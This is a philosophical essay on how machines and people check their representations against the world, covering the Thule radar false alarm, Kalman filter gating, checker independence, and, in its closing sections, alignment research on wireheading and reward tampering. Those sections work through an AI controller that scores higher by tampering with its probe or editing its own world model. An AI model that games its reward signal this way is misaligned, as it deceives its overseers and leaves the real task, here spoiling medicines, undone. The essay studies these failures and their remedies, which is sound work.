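Decades earlier, Smith had discussed a real system that was in contact with the world and misread it. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported it as a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the system's stated certainty as 99.9 per cent.

The system correctly detected something large coming over the horizon where an attack would appear. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* remarks that the radars "worked too well". The echoes came from a real object, and the signal depended on that object as the engineers intended, so the connection was sound. But the designers had not thought of the moon, and the system's model of the sky did not include a huge, distant and harmless reflector.

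Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, uses the alarm to distinguish a program's relationship to its model from the model's relationship to the world. A program works in terms of a model that includes only some features of the world. A drug-dosing program, for instance, takes account of a patient's weight but not their taste in music. Logicians have an exact theory of how programs correspond to models, but in Smith's view they had no theory of how models correspond to the world.

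Smith's target was program verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification. Programmers write the specification in terms of the same model as the program, so a proof shows only that the two descriptions agree. Smith imagines a program that must find numbers A and B whose product is C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is useless. A proof for the Thule system would likewise have shown that it handled echoes as specified, without accounting for the moon. Simulations have the same limit because they also run inside the model.

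Ladkin, in *Limiting Program Verification*, replies that Smith exaggerates in claiming that every abstraction does some violence to its subject. Someone who counts five oranges in a bowl ignores nearly everything about them, yet "five" may be exactly true of the oranges. Proof can therefore establish a good deal about systems whose requirements are mathematical. Ladkin agrees, however, that a proof does not guarantee that a program does what people intended, and that requirements are the likely weak point. This applies to Thule, where the system could have counted its echoes perfectly and still been wrong about their cause.

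People stopped the error from spreading. As Smith tells it, an informal conference considered that international tensions were fairly low, that the system was new, and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Wright notes that accounts of the mood differ, some describing calm and others something close to panic. The radar's model had no way to take into account the considerations Smith lists. Like the coffee drinker, the officers received a result that made little sense and suspected a mistake.

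The officers' success is weaker support for Smith's later theory than it seems. They corrected the radar's error by relying on their general picture of the political situation, which can also mislead. Wright warns that people might read the same ambiguous data differently when tensions are high. If Khrushchev had been in Moscow during a crisis, good judgment might have led the officers to believe the false alarm.

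A later incident in the same sort of system was a failure of grounding. On 9 November 1979, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), software simulating a Soviet attack got into the live warning display of the North American air defence command. A military aide telephoned the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. In a third call, the aide said other warning systems showed no launches. The display had lost its connection to the sky, and restoring that connection would have fixed the problem. This remedy would not have worked in 1960, because the connection was already intact and a stronger radar would only have given a clearer echo from the moon.

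Smith did think in 1985 that a system could check its model against the world by acting. An industrial robot that reaches for a wheel can check with its cameras and force sensors whether its model of the wheel was right. But to learn from this, the robot needs adequate senses, the ability to assess what they deliver, the resources to revise its model, and the chance to recover from small mistakes, which a missile-warning system may never get. Smith didn't draw a sharp line between machines and people here. Both reason from partial models, and he thought that a person with only seconds to decide on a nuclear strike should worry us for much the same reasons as a computer.

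### Haugeland on results that cannot stand

Smith took the demand that a system must "give a damn" from the philosopher John Haugeland, who gives the account behind it in his essay "Truth and Rule-Following", from the book *Having Thought* (1998). Henry Jackman examines that account in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*.

Haugeland starts with a version of the puzzle of the two walls, in which someone sees a distant cow and takes it for a deer. He explains the mistake by conflicts among the person's present findings, whereas teleosemantics would explain it by the history of the detector.

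Haugeland uses chess to distinguish two sorts of skill. Mundane skills are the abilities to recognise and move the pieces. Constitutive skills are the abilities to tell whether what happens on the board accords with the rules that make it chess. Outside chess, seeing an animal as a deer from far away and as a cow close up both use mundane skills, and the two sightings conflict only for someone who also holds that deer do not turn into cows. For that person, all the later sightings of a cow can, in Haugeland's phrase, "gang up on" the first sighting of a deer.

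The controller in the two-probe refrigerator can store 7 from one probe and 11 from the other indefinitely. The readings conflict only if something in the system rules out the air being at both temperatures at once. An extra connection to the world therefore doesn't help find errors until the system also has a standard for which combinations are impossible.

Haugeland calls the ruled-out possibilities the "excluded zone". They must be things that a person could recognise if they happened, such as a rook moving diagonally, since otherwise nothing could count as a violation. Someone who gave up the rule about deer and cows at the first conflict would never discover a mistake about either, so Haugeland also requires commitment, a resolve not to let impossible results stand. The person must find out what went wrong and fix it or, failing that, "give up the game" by abandoning that whole way of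 understanding the things in question.

Agreement with other people can't replace this commitment. A greeting is proper if everyone in a community treats it as proper, but everyone could be wrong about the animals on a hillside. Haugeland thought any account of objectivity had to allow for that kind of error.

Jackman objects that Haugeland's account lets us drop a standard because it is unworkable, but not find it false. If all cats turned out to have always been robots, and being an animal is part of the standard for cats, Haugeland would have to say that there were never any cats. Jackman thinks we should say that cats exist and that we had a false belief about them. If Jackman is right, Haugeland's committed observer corrects individual perceptions but takes the standards as ground truth.

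Smith also wants a system to hold its way of registering the world to account. Thule needed corrections at both levels. The officers first rejected the report of missiles, and within a few weeks, according to Wright, scientists had reliably stopped the moon from causing false alarms. The coffee example is less helpful in showing how a system should decide which level is at fault. Someone would never learn anything surprising if they always blamed the observation, but would believe that cups can leap if they always blamed the standard.

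### How much the standard demands

People often fail to defer to the world. They ignore evidence, defend old opinions and misremember things with confidence. Smith's article credits humans with judgment only "at their best", and the passages Mitchell quotes describe judgment as an ideal that human thinking should aspire to. If most people fall short of this standard much of the time, it seems a poor way to distinguish them from machines.

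Part of the difficulty is that Smith uses the word "judgment" broadly, to include ethical commitment and something like practical wisdom as well as the ability to tell an object from a description of it. Keer finds it hard to know how to relate to an idea that covers so much. A person can also have some of these qualities without the others. A burglar listening for the click of a lock defers carefully to the facts about the lock without any concern for justice. Whether a system takes its representations as the truth depends only on the ability to tell an object from a description of it, which people use whenever they find that their keys are not where they remembered leaving them.

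Smith can also distinguish having a capacity from using it. A person who ignored the evidence can come to see that as a failure, and others can hold them responsible for it. In 1985 he pointed out that armies punish soldiers who obey certain orders blindly. We expect instructions to be incomplete, and rely on people's judgment when the instructions don't fit the situation. This is a fair reply, but it helps more to distinguish kinds of system than to tell good decisions from bad ones. If a pharmacist could have checked the air but didn't, the medicines are as warm as they would be if nobody could have checked.

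For practical purposes, then, good enough reckoning might be all we need. The fix at Thule supports this, since scientists dealt with the moon in a few weeks without having to make the radar care about anything. Smith answers in the last line of the 1985 paper that "there will always be another moon-rise". The later false alarms support him, because each fix dealt with a fault that people had already discovered. The simulated attack of 1979 was followed by another false alarm in June 1980, when a failing computer chip replaced some of the zeros in messages about missile launches with 2s.

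But the events of 1980 do not clearly favour judgment over reckoning. According to the National Security Archive, commanders could call off further action because the missile sensors showed nothing amiss. A machine could check a warning against the sensors. Smith's case is strongest where surprises are harmful and hard to list in advance, and it is weak for a task like counting oranges. For tasks in between, the choice depends on how often each system goes wrong and how badly, which we cannot learn from the distinction between reckoning and judgment.

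More seriously, Smith gives no mechanism for caring. Keer cannot tell which parts of the book sketch a definite mechanism and which leave room for a future theory. David Chapman, commenting on Keer's post without having read the book, guesses that the book's key observation is that genuine thought about things requires caring about the world, but nobody clearly understands what such caring could be. Smith wrote that no approach to AI had begun to address how to construct judgment, and Mitchell thinks this was still true in 2026.

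Without a mechanism or a test, nobody can check whether a particular machine fails a condition, even if the condition is real. Schrier, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, explains Smith's point by saying that no existing algorithm could, even in principle, balk at an impossible input. Taken literally, that is false, since an ordinary online form can reject a birth date in the future. Smith must want more than refusal, but what more he wants depends on what "caring" means.

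### What caring adds

In its everyday sense, caring is a feeling. If two controllers respond in the same way to every disagreement between their probes, but one also feels worried, the worried one is no better at finding out the air temperature. Its worry may bear on whether it really understands what it is doing, which was Smith's larger concern, but it doesn't help explain how the controller finds errors.

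Worry often leads people to check, but it can also stop them, as when someone dreads a diagnosis so much that they refuse to look at the test results. Smith seems to have seen this danger, because Mitchell reports that he called for a "dispassionate passion", a commitment to the world that remains fair and open-minded. Someone with that commitment cares about getting the answer right, whatever it turns out to be.

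Schrier interprets caring in terms of survival. A living thing that reacts to an unrealistic picture of its surroundings is in trouble, whereas an AI system has no body to suffer the consequences. Smith's article supports this interpretation, since it requires "real-world threats to which the system is vulnerable". Harnad's mushroom forager meets this requirement, and illness corrects the forager's mistakes.

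Dretske's bacteria also have their lives at stake, yet a bacterium led astray by a magnet never looks for the error. So having its life at stake does not make a system defer to the world. It doesn't seem necessary either, because a laboratory analyst can find a mistake in a measurement of lead while in no danger from the lead. A defender of Smith could say that the analyst is conscientious only because humans evolved under threat. That may be how conscientiousness arose, but the Swamp LLM showed that a mechanism's history is separate from how it works now. Caution also helps a system survive as much as true beliefs do. A forager who avoids every mushroom that looks slightly suspicious may live a long time with many false beliefs.

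The remaining reading is closest to Haugeland's idea of commitment. It holds that a mismatch matters to a system if the system is stably disposed not to leave conflicts unresolved, to look for their source, and to change whatever proves to be at fault, including its own assumptions. Smith's examples require only this disposition. The coffee drinker has it, and so does the stick's owner who goes looking for the original. This reading also fits Smith's view, reported by Schrier, that genuinely intelligent machines are possible in principle.

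Someone who thinks caring is more than a disposition can ask what would keep the disposition stable when checking takes a lot of work, or when nobody foresaw the conflict. Smith imagines a child who has allowed some catastrophe and protests, "But I did everything you said!" We entrust childcare to adults because no list of instructions can include everything that matters. This is a good reason to want a broad and persistent disposition. But a disposition can be broad and persistent without a feeling or a threat to the system's existence. Both qualities come in degrees, and we can test for them by giving a system conflicts that its designers did not plan for.

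A controller disposed only to remove disagreement between its probes might do so by switching one of them off. To defer to the world, it would have to favor the change that brings its estimate closer to the air temperature, and it would have to identify that change from the readings it had.

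## The view that what counts is the machinery for detecting and repairing errors

The way a controller's parts are connected largely determines whether it can detect which of two readings is closer to the air temperature. Reynolds's account of error centres on these connections. He grants that a language model's states may have content and its words may refer to things, but argues that neither gives the model a way to correct a new mistake.

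Some philosophers call chatbot output "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech without concern for the truth. Smith likewise demanded that a system care about the truth. Reynolds thinks the trouble is that the relevant facts have no way into the output, so the remedy is to give them one rather than to improve the system's attitude.

A model by itself seldom has such routes. Reynolds assesses an "arrangement", meaning a model together with whatever prompts, records, tools, sensors, checkers and reviewers can still affect its output on a given task. Without this limit, we could credit every chatbot with all the resources of human science. The technician who recalibrates the refrigerator's probe each January belongs to the arrangement if we are asking about errors over several years, but not if we are asking about medicines that will spoil in December.

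### Inherited and live answerability

Much of what people write has already been corrected. Editors catch slips, scientists repeat measurements, and textbook writers drop claims that failed. A model trained on this text can answer well because of corrections people made years earlier. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability, or inherited constraint. Live answerability requires that a mismatch arising now can affect what the arrangement produces now. If Poland moved its capital, a model with no access to news would lack live answerability on that question, and its answer of "Warsaw" would depend only on inherited constraint.

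Corrections to training texts affect a model differently depending on their purpose. Propagandists also revise their texts, but they do it to persuade people or suit the party. A model trained on their work inherits the effects of those revisions, which do nothing to make its answers depend on the facts.

Any correction a model gets during training, such as from raters in preference tuning, stops when training ends. Reynolds accepts that running a model's code against tests, or its proofs through a checker, during training can give real control over the model's errors, but only those the tests or checker cover. A model that learned arithmetic this way "still can't tell you whether today's figure is right".

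Live correction can also be short-lived. A user who points out a mistake in a chat may get a better answer, but unless the software saves a note, the next chat starts with the same model, which can repeat the mistake.

Reynolds supports the separation of error repair from reference with a character invented by Mandelkern and Linzen. Izzy has lived in a sensory-deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through a screen of text. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that Izzy's words refer, while Bender and Koller hold that their octopus's signals do not. Yet Izzy and the octopus have the same limitation, because an error that never shows up in the text they receive cannot change what they write.

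### Five features of corrective control

Reynolds uses "corrective control" to mean having live, sufficiently independent ways to detect and repair new mismatches. It depends on five features, and a thermometer in one of his examples lacks only the last. A monitor compares the thermometer with a separate standard and correctly raises an alert when the thermometer drifts, but everyone ignores the alerts.

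Suppose the pharmacy fits a monitor of this kind to its refrigerator. We can see what each feature contributes by breaking a different one each time.

- **Target access** means that changes in the thing itself reach the arrangement. The monitor would lack it if someone had left its sensor in a cupboard.
- **Detectability** means that the arrangement can register a mismatch against a standard it can consult. A monitor that stored both temperatures and never compared them would lack it.
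- **Independence of the check** means that the checking signal doesn't merely repeat the error. A monitor wired to the drifted probe would agree with it forever.
- **Attribution** means that the mismatch is specific enough to guide a response. A lamp marked "fault", which might refer to the probe, the compressor or the door, gives the staff little to act on.
- **Effective uptake** means that the mismatch can lead to a change that improves matters, and early enough to be useful. The ignored monitor has the other four features and lacks this one.

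Reynolds counts the people who ignore the alerts as part of the arrangement, so their inaction means that the arrangement lacks a capacity, not just that it has a poor record of using one.

The features have to lie along a single connected path. A pharmacy with an excellent reference thermometer in one room and a conscientious technician in another has no corrective control if nothing links them. The features come in degrees, and Reynolds chooses not to combine them into a score because a more independent check may give less information about what went wrong.

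Two useful measures of control are how often a system repairs an error when there is one and how often it spoils something that was right. The number of corrections does not measure control, because a nearly flawless system may hardly ever need to correct anything, while a bad one may make many corrections even with a mediocre checker.

Effective uptake makes the account look circular. If it means the capacity to make an improving change, then arrangements with effective uptake can improve by definition. Reynolds tries to avoid this by fixing the target, the range of disturbances and the criterion of improvement in advance, and by judging the features from how the arrangement works before looking at its results. These steps make the account informative only if its predictions are good.

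### Predictions and proposed tests

On this view, adding a route should generally help with tasks that need it and do little for the rest. A text-only system should do well where there is plenty of stable, repetitive writing, and badly on recent events, obscure sources, local observations and exact quantities. It should also preserve patterns better than particulars. Such a model can discuss a field sensibly and still invent the quotations, reference numbers and author lists that people would need to check its claims. Few systems in use today are text-only, and Reynolds treats the case as a baseline.

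Retrieval, which adds documents from a search to the model's input, should fix many of those invented references but should not help much when the answer requires a new measurement. It can also fail while appearing to work, for example when the index is out of date or a passage matches the wording of the question but not its substance. Reynolds calls a route "decorative" when it supplies no real constraint.

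Tools such as calculators and code interpreters should help when the model picks the right one and uses the result, especially when a failed test leads it to revise its work. They also introduce new errors, since code can pass a test without doing what the user wanted. Adding images or sound should improve the model's ability to recognize objects more than its ability to make calibrated measurements. For example, a camera can show that the refrigerator door is open without showing the air temperature to the nearest degree.

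Human feedback should improve a model's conversation first. It should improve accuracy mainly where the raters have evidence about the facts, because otherwise it trains the model to match what raters approve of, which a flattering chatbot may do very accurately.

Reynolds proposes tests of these predictions but has not yet run them on real systems. One test uses two sets of medical questions. Guidelines or institutional records can answer the first set, while the second requires a current observation or measurement of a particular patient. Retrieval should mainly help with the first set, and a measuring tool with the second. If retrieval alone helped equally with both, that would count against the distinction between the two routes.

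Reynolds points out that success here would not be very impressive, because anyone who thinks relevant information helps would predict the same result. He therefore sets a harder test, in which the account must predict the results of new combinations of routes and tasks better than a simpler model based only on what relevant information each arrangement receives. If the simpler model does as well, the account loses its claim to predictive value, though it could still correctly describe why the ignored monitor fails.

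### What experiments on checkers have found

Another proposed test compares two equally accurate checkers that have the same information, one from the generator's own lineage and one trained separately. The checker that shares fewer of the generator's errors should be more useful.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, ran something close to this with 37 open models, which solved problems from nine benchmarks and judged one another's solutions. The study measures the benefit of a checker as

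gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct).

If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain from checking is 15 percentage points. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. A checker was more likely to accept wrong answers the more its own solutions resembled the solver's.

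This supports the prediction, though the checkers were not matched as Reynolds would want. Another explanation for part of the result is that some of the stronger models already checked their work while solving the problems (one family did so in 96% of its outputs), which left fewer errors for a second self-check to find.

A checker with access to the evidence can still repeat the error. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers while still given the image. On average the models accepted 71% of the wrong answers, and each was more likely to accept its own mistakes than those of other models. Hiding the original answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, since in 79% of the cases that had gone wrong it gave the same answer or a compatible one.

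Asking a narrower question helped. In Jin and colleagues' method, the model answers again from scratch and identifies a visible feature on which its two answers disagree. A fresh copy of the model, which sees neither answer, then describes that feature, and its description settles the disagreement. This method accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than the best method that only re-solved the problem.

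The same model did all the work, so an independent check doesn't require a different checker. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) offers similar evidence, since small models became much better at judging their own solutions after training on that task. Reynolds's definition allows for this because it concerns how often the check repeats an error, and a shared origin is only a clue to how often that happens.

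### Deferring by degrees

Even a good check leaves open how far a system should move when a reading contradicts what it expected. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960 and NASA used to navigate the Apollo spacecraft, gives an exact answer under certain assumptions. For a single quantity, the equations in Welch and Bishop (1995), in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, reduce to

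new estimate = expectation + K × (reading − expectation), where K = P / (P + R).

P is the variance of the expectation, meaning the average square of its error, and R is the variance of the reading. K lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the expectation is very uncertain, which moves the estimate nearly all the way to the reading, and close to 0 when the expectation is very certain, which leaves the estimate almost unchanged.

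Suppose the refrigerator's software models how the cabinet warms and cools. It predicts 6 °C, and the probe reads 10 °C. Let R be 1, so the probe is typically off by a degree. If P is 4, the prediction is typically off by two degrees. K is then 4/5, and the new estimate is 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 9.2 °C. That is above the limit of 8 °C, so the compressor starts. If P is 0.01, K is about 0.01 and the estimate is 6.04 °C, so the compressor stays off.

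Many filters also have a gate, which discards any reading that differs too much from the expectation. *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2018) gives the variance of this difference, which in this simple case is P + R. A gate at three standard deviations therefore discards a reading that differs from the expectation by more than 3 × √(P + R).

| P | K | Estimate without a gate | Width of the gate | What happens to the reading of 10 °C |
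|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 9.2 °C | 6.7 degrees | It passes, and the estimate becomes 9.2 °C |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 6.04 °C | 3.0 degrees | The gate discards it, and the estimate stays at 6 °C |

In the second case the gate has nearly the same width as the pharmacy's rule for ignoring its second probe. The gate makes a large difference over time. If the air really is at 10 °C, the model keeps predicting no change and K stays at about 0.01, then an ungated estimate would still rise above 8 after about 70 readings of 10. With the gate, those readings would never move the estimate. But real readings scatter, so a few low ones would pass the gate by chance and slowly pull the estimate up.

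### How a filter comes to ignore good readings

P itself may be wrong. After each reading, the filter reduces it by the rule

new P = (1 − K) × old P.

Starting from 4, P falls to 0.8 after one reading and to about 0.01 after a hundred, if the software assumes that the temperature doesn't otherwise change. P is the error the filter would have if its model were right, so this rule doesn't use the values of the readings. P falls by the same amount whether they agree with the expectation or contradict it.

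Designers normally add some variance back between readings to allow for what the model leaves out, such as an open door. Welch and Bishop note that this amount is usually harder to determine than the sensor's noise. If the added variance is too small, the filter's calculated error can shrink much faster than its real error. The filter then gives new readings less and less weight, and its estimate can move away from the truth while its calculated error stays small, which engineers call divergence. According to *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (2024), filters that rely on approximations are especially prone to overconfidence when the sensor is very precise, because approximation errors then make up more of the total error.

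A lunar lander failed in a related way in April 2023. According to ispace (2023), the company that built it, the lander passed over a cliff about three kilometres high at the rim of a crater, and its measured altitude rose sharply. The software had a rule for rejecting altitudes too far from its own estimate, in case the sensor broke, so it treated the sensor as broken and ignored its altitude data from then on. The estimate reached zero while the lander was still about five kilometres up. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then apparently fell.

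The lander had access to its altitude, its sensor was not repeating the estimate's error, and it detected the mismatch between them. It attributed the mismatch to a specific source, but the wrong one. ispace had changed the landing site late in the project, and its simulations had not adequately covered the terrain on the new route. Reynolds requires only that attribution be specific enough to guide a response, so in his terms the lander's failure counts as a lack of effective uptake. A clearer requirement would be that the arrangement have some means of finding out which source is wrong.

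Gates are still useful. NASA has flown filters of this family on well over a hundred Shuttle missions, and Carpenter and D'Souza write that no failure was ever attributed to one. They consider gates essential in filters that approximate curved relationships with straight lines, because a very large discrepancy makes the approximation inaccurate. But they want operators to be able to force a reading through the gate, or to reset P while keeping the current estimate. They also recommend keeping a backup estimate for comparison when something seems wrong.

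A high K doesn't solve the problem either, because it pulls the estimate toward the reading, and the reading may be wrong. Suppose the probe still reads four degrees low, the air is at 11 °C, and the software correctly expects 11. The probe reads 7. With P at 4, the estimate becomes 11 − 0.8 × 4 = 7.8 °C, and the compressor stays off while the medicines spoil. With P at 0.01, the gate discards the reading, the estimate stays at 11, and the compressor starts. These are the same settings that failed when the model was wrong instead of the probe.

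The formula can't distinguish these cases because R describes random scatter around the true value, not a constant offset. NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) recommends estimating a sensor's offset along with everything else. But a single reading of 7 could mean air at 7 with no offset or air at 11 with an offset of −4, so the filter needs a second source of evidence, such as another instrument or a model of how the temperature should behave.

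Some systems have to rely heavily on their models. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues, 2017) describes models with about a billion variables and only about ten million observations to compare them with. The models have to supply the rest, including conditions over parts of the ocean where nobody is measuring.

### The regress of checkers

A sceptic can object that a second source is only another representation, as are the drift monitor's standard, the proof checker's verdict and the technician's notes. Either every check needs a further check and the process never ends, or it stops somewhere and the system still takes the last check as ground truth.

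The best reply is that a check can be useful without being final or infallible, as long as it tends to go wrong on different occasions from the thing it checks. Suppose that one probe in a hundred has drifted badly. If probes drift independently, both probes in a two-probe refrigerator will be bad in about one case in ten thousand, and even then they will agree only if they have drifted in the same direction by a similar amount. When the two agree, the most likely explanation is the temperature of the air, which affects them both, so their agreement is evidence even if neither probe has been certified as perfect. Reynolds makes the same point about witnesses, whose agreement is stronger evidence when they did not get their story from a common source.

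This depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the probes come from one manufacturer, and in one refrigerator in two hundred both come from the same defective batch. The two probes will then be wrong together at least fifty times as often as the simple calculation suggests, and adding a third from that batch will not help.

An airliner that crashed near Perpignan in 2008 had three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The French accident investigators, the BEA, report that two of them stopped moving in level flight. FlightGlobal reports that a maintenance company had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without protecting the sensors. Water got into at least two of them and froze at altitude. The crew didn't realise the sensors had failed, and stalled the aircraft during a low-speed test. If two of three sensors freeze at similar values, a system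 that follows the majority will reject the working one.

Statisticians can put a number on this sort of overlap. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) looked at an automatic grader's mistakes on sets of eight answers that a small language model gave to the same question. The correlation between the mistakes within a set was ρ = 0.53. The number of independent cases that n correlated ones are worth is

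n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which comes to 1.7 for the eight answers. However many answers one adds, the figure never rises above 1/ρ, or about 1.9. The overlap was strongest for answers with fractions, square roots and other structure that the grader had to interpret, much like the rope tension that a grader wrongly marked down. The study concerns one grader and many answers, but the same arithmetic would apply to many checkers with equally correlated errors, and eight of those would be worth fewer than two.

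So the reply from independence needs evidence that the checks are independent, and the sceptic can ask where that evidence comes from. Reynolds would run the generator and the checker on the same cases and count how often they make the same mistake. But somebody has to judge which answers are right, and that judgement could be wrong too. A system can investigate any particular shared cause it suspects, for example by buying a probe from another manufacturer or putting the existing ones in melting ice, but it can't rule out every shared cause at once. If every thermometer and every reference standard had the same error, comparing them would never reveal it.

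That is a real limit, but the machinery still makes most of the practical difference it seemed to make. A pharmacy with two separately made probes and a technician who investigates disagreements will probably find a four-degree drift, and a pharmacy with one probe won't. But the machinery can't determine its own target. The refrigerator whose goal was the logged figure could have all five features with respect to the log. It could notice a stray entry, confirm it against a backup copy, trace the cause and correct it within seconds, while the air was still at 11 °C.

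## The view that the difference lies in what the system is trying to achieve

AI alignment researchers, who study how to give AI systems the goals that people intend, have a general argument for why a well-informed system can look after its log and neglect the air. An agent chooses actions by combining its beliefs about their outcomes with a goal that ranks those outcomes. Better beliefs help it reach whatever the goal ranks highest. If the goal ranks sensor readings, accurate beliefs about the air, the probe and the wiring help the agent get good readings with the least effort.

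A capable agent of this kind must know something about its surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can achieve goals that take many steps, we can recover an approximate model of its environment from its behaviour alone. The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent achieves longer goals or fails less often. But the theorem takes the goals as given, so knowing that an agent has a good world model doesn't tell us what it uses the model for.

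### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made the argument precise in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), by imagining an agent that can rewrite its own observations before it receives them. Ordinarily an agent sends an action to its environment and gets an observation back. Ring and Orseau put a "delusion box" on the return path. The inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives

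o = d(oᵉ).

The agent chooses d as part of its action. At the start, d leaves every observation unchanged.

The agents in the argument are variants of AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Marcus Hutter devised and that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history and takes the action with the highest expected utility, a number for how well a history meets the goal. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough to be confident that the box exists. The agent knows that it would be reading its own forgeries, so it is not deceived.

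They consider four agents, which differ in what earns them utility. A reinforcement-learning agent gets its utility from a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation, and it can set the box to deliver 1 every time. Let p be its probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects from honest work. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), which generously assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

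p > 1 / (2 − r),

if not sooner. If it expects 0.5 from honest work, it needs to be two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure.

A goal-seeking agent succeeds once, when its observations fit a fixed description, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If forging the right observations takes two steps and achieving the goal takes five, the agent will use the box whenever forging has more than a one in eight chance of working. A prediction-seeking agent earns utility by correctly predicting its next observation, so it sets the box to produce a sequence it can always predict.

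The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many candidate environments as possible by some later time. Observations it writes itself don't help, because they fit every environment that contains a box. To tell those environments apart, it needs observations from the inner environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that an ideal version of this agent "will not consistently use" the box. They argue for these results informally, without full proofs.

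The reinforcement-learning agent is the most instructive of the four, because it can forge its rewards and leave the rest of its observations alone. Ring and Orseau also let the environment overwrite the agent's program. Under some simplifying assumptions, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. It has good reason to watch the world, since something might interrupt its forged rewards. In Reynolds's terms, it could have excellent corrective control over its beliefs about such threats.

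This use of the box is a form of wireheading, a term from experiments in which rats pressed a bar to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) proves a simpler version of the result. If some action is always available and always yields the maximum observed reward, and honest work always yields less, then the best policy is to take that action in every state. Both results concern ideal agents, so experiments are needed to determine whether trained systems learn to satisfy a signal instead of doing the task.

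*Math for AI safety* (2026) distinguishes having preferences over observations from valuing what the agent learns. A knowledge-seeker, which has only the second, would be hard to use as a refrigerator controller because it might let the medicines spoil if that produced more informative readings.

### Hibbard's two steps

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard looks for a remedy that would work for agents with ordinary jobs. He starts with his dogs, which he cannot see or hear at the moment. He judges them to be reasonably happy because in his mental model they are resting in the kitchen. The model came from observations, but the judgement is about the dogs in the model. Someone who wants their dogs to be well has a reason to avoid delusions about them.

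Hibbard's agent does the same in two steps. First it finds the model q that best explains its history h of actions and observations, which means the model that maximises P(h | q) × ρ(q), where ρ(q) is higher for simpler models. Then it computes utility from the states that the environment goes through according to q:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

Here z is a possible sequence of hidden states. The formula averages the utility of all such sequences, weighting each by its probability under the model.

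In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, a variable is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps, and then its value is chosen again at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value, and it can overwrite its own view of the variable. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average score of 0.875, compared with 0.5 if it overwrites its view. The agent therefore keeps watching, because it needs to see the variable to predict it.

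Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove anything about agents in general. The incentive to keep watching also depends on the world being somewhat unpredictable. In a fully deterministic world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would gain nothing from further observations.

### Tampering with the probe

The refrigerator example shows how much the choice of scoring rule can matter. Suppose the compressor fails and the air warms to 11 °C. This time the probe is accurate, and the controller is an AI agent that can either order a repair, which will bring the air down to 5 °C, or adjust the probe to read 5 °C while the air stays at 11 °C. Success adds 10 points to the agent's score, the repair subtracts 3 and tampering subtracts 1.

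| Action | Air | Reading | Scored on the reading | Scored on the modelled temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the compressor | 5 °C | 5 °C | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Tamper with the probe | 11 °C | 5 °C | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Do nothing | 11 °C | 11 °C | 0 | 0 |

The agent has the same beliefs under both rules, and it correctly predicts that tampering will leave the air at 11 °C. Under the first rule, this prediction doesn't affect the total, and tampering scores higher, 9 to 7. Under the second, it makes tampering score lower, −1 to 7.

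The pharmacy could keep the first rule and seal the probe. If the seal raised the deduction for tampering to 4 points, repair would score 7 and tampering 6. But in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) don't expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable, since a capable enough agent may find a way round most defences. If the system were scored on the modelled temperature instead, tampering would lose even with no deduction.

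The philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people would enter a machine that gave them wonderful experiences but cut them off from the real world. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) remark that a reinforcement-learning agent would enter it, but an agent with a utility function over states of the world would not.

### Which model does the scoring

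The modelled temperature is a state of the agent, and the agent may be able to change it. A third option for the controller is to edit its world model so that from tomorrow it will believe the air is at 5 °C, whatever the probe reads. Making this edit subtracts 1 from the total. If tomorrow's outcome is scored with tomorrow's model, the total is 10 − 1 = 9, and self-deception beats repair just as tampering did. Today's model predicts warm air and a deluded controller, so scoring with it gives a total of −1.

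Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe a choice between simulating evaluations and evaluating simulations. An agent can predict its future evaluations and try to make them favourable, or predict what will happen and evaluate that by its present standard. They applied the idea to the function that computes rewards. Everitt and colleagues extend it to the agent's model of the world in the 2019 paper. The present version is safe to judge by because it already exists when the agent acts, so the action can't change it.

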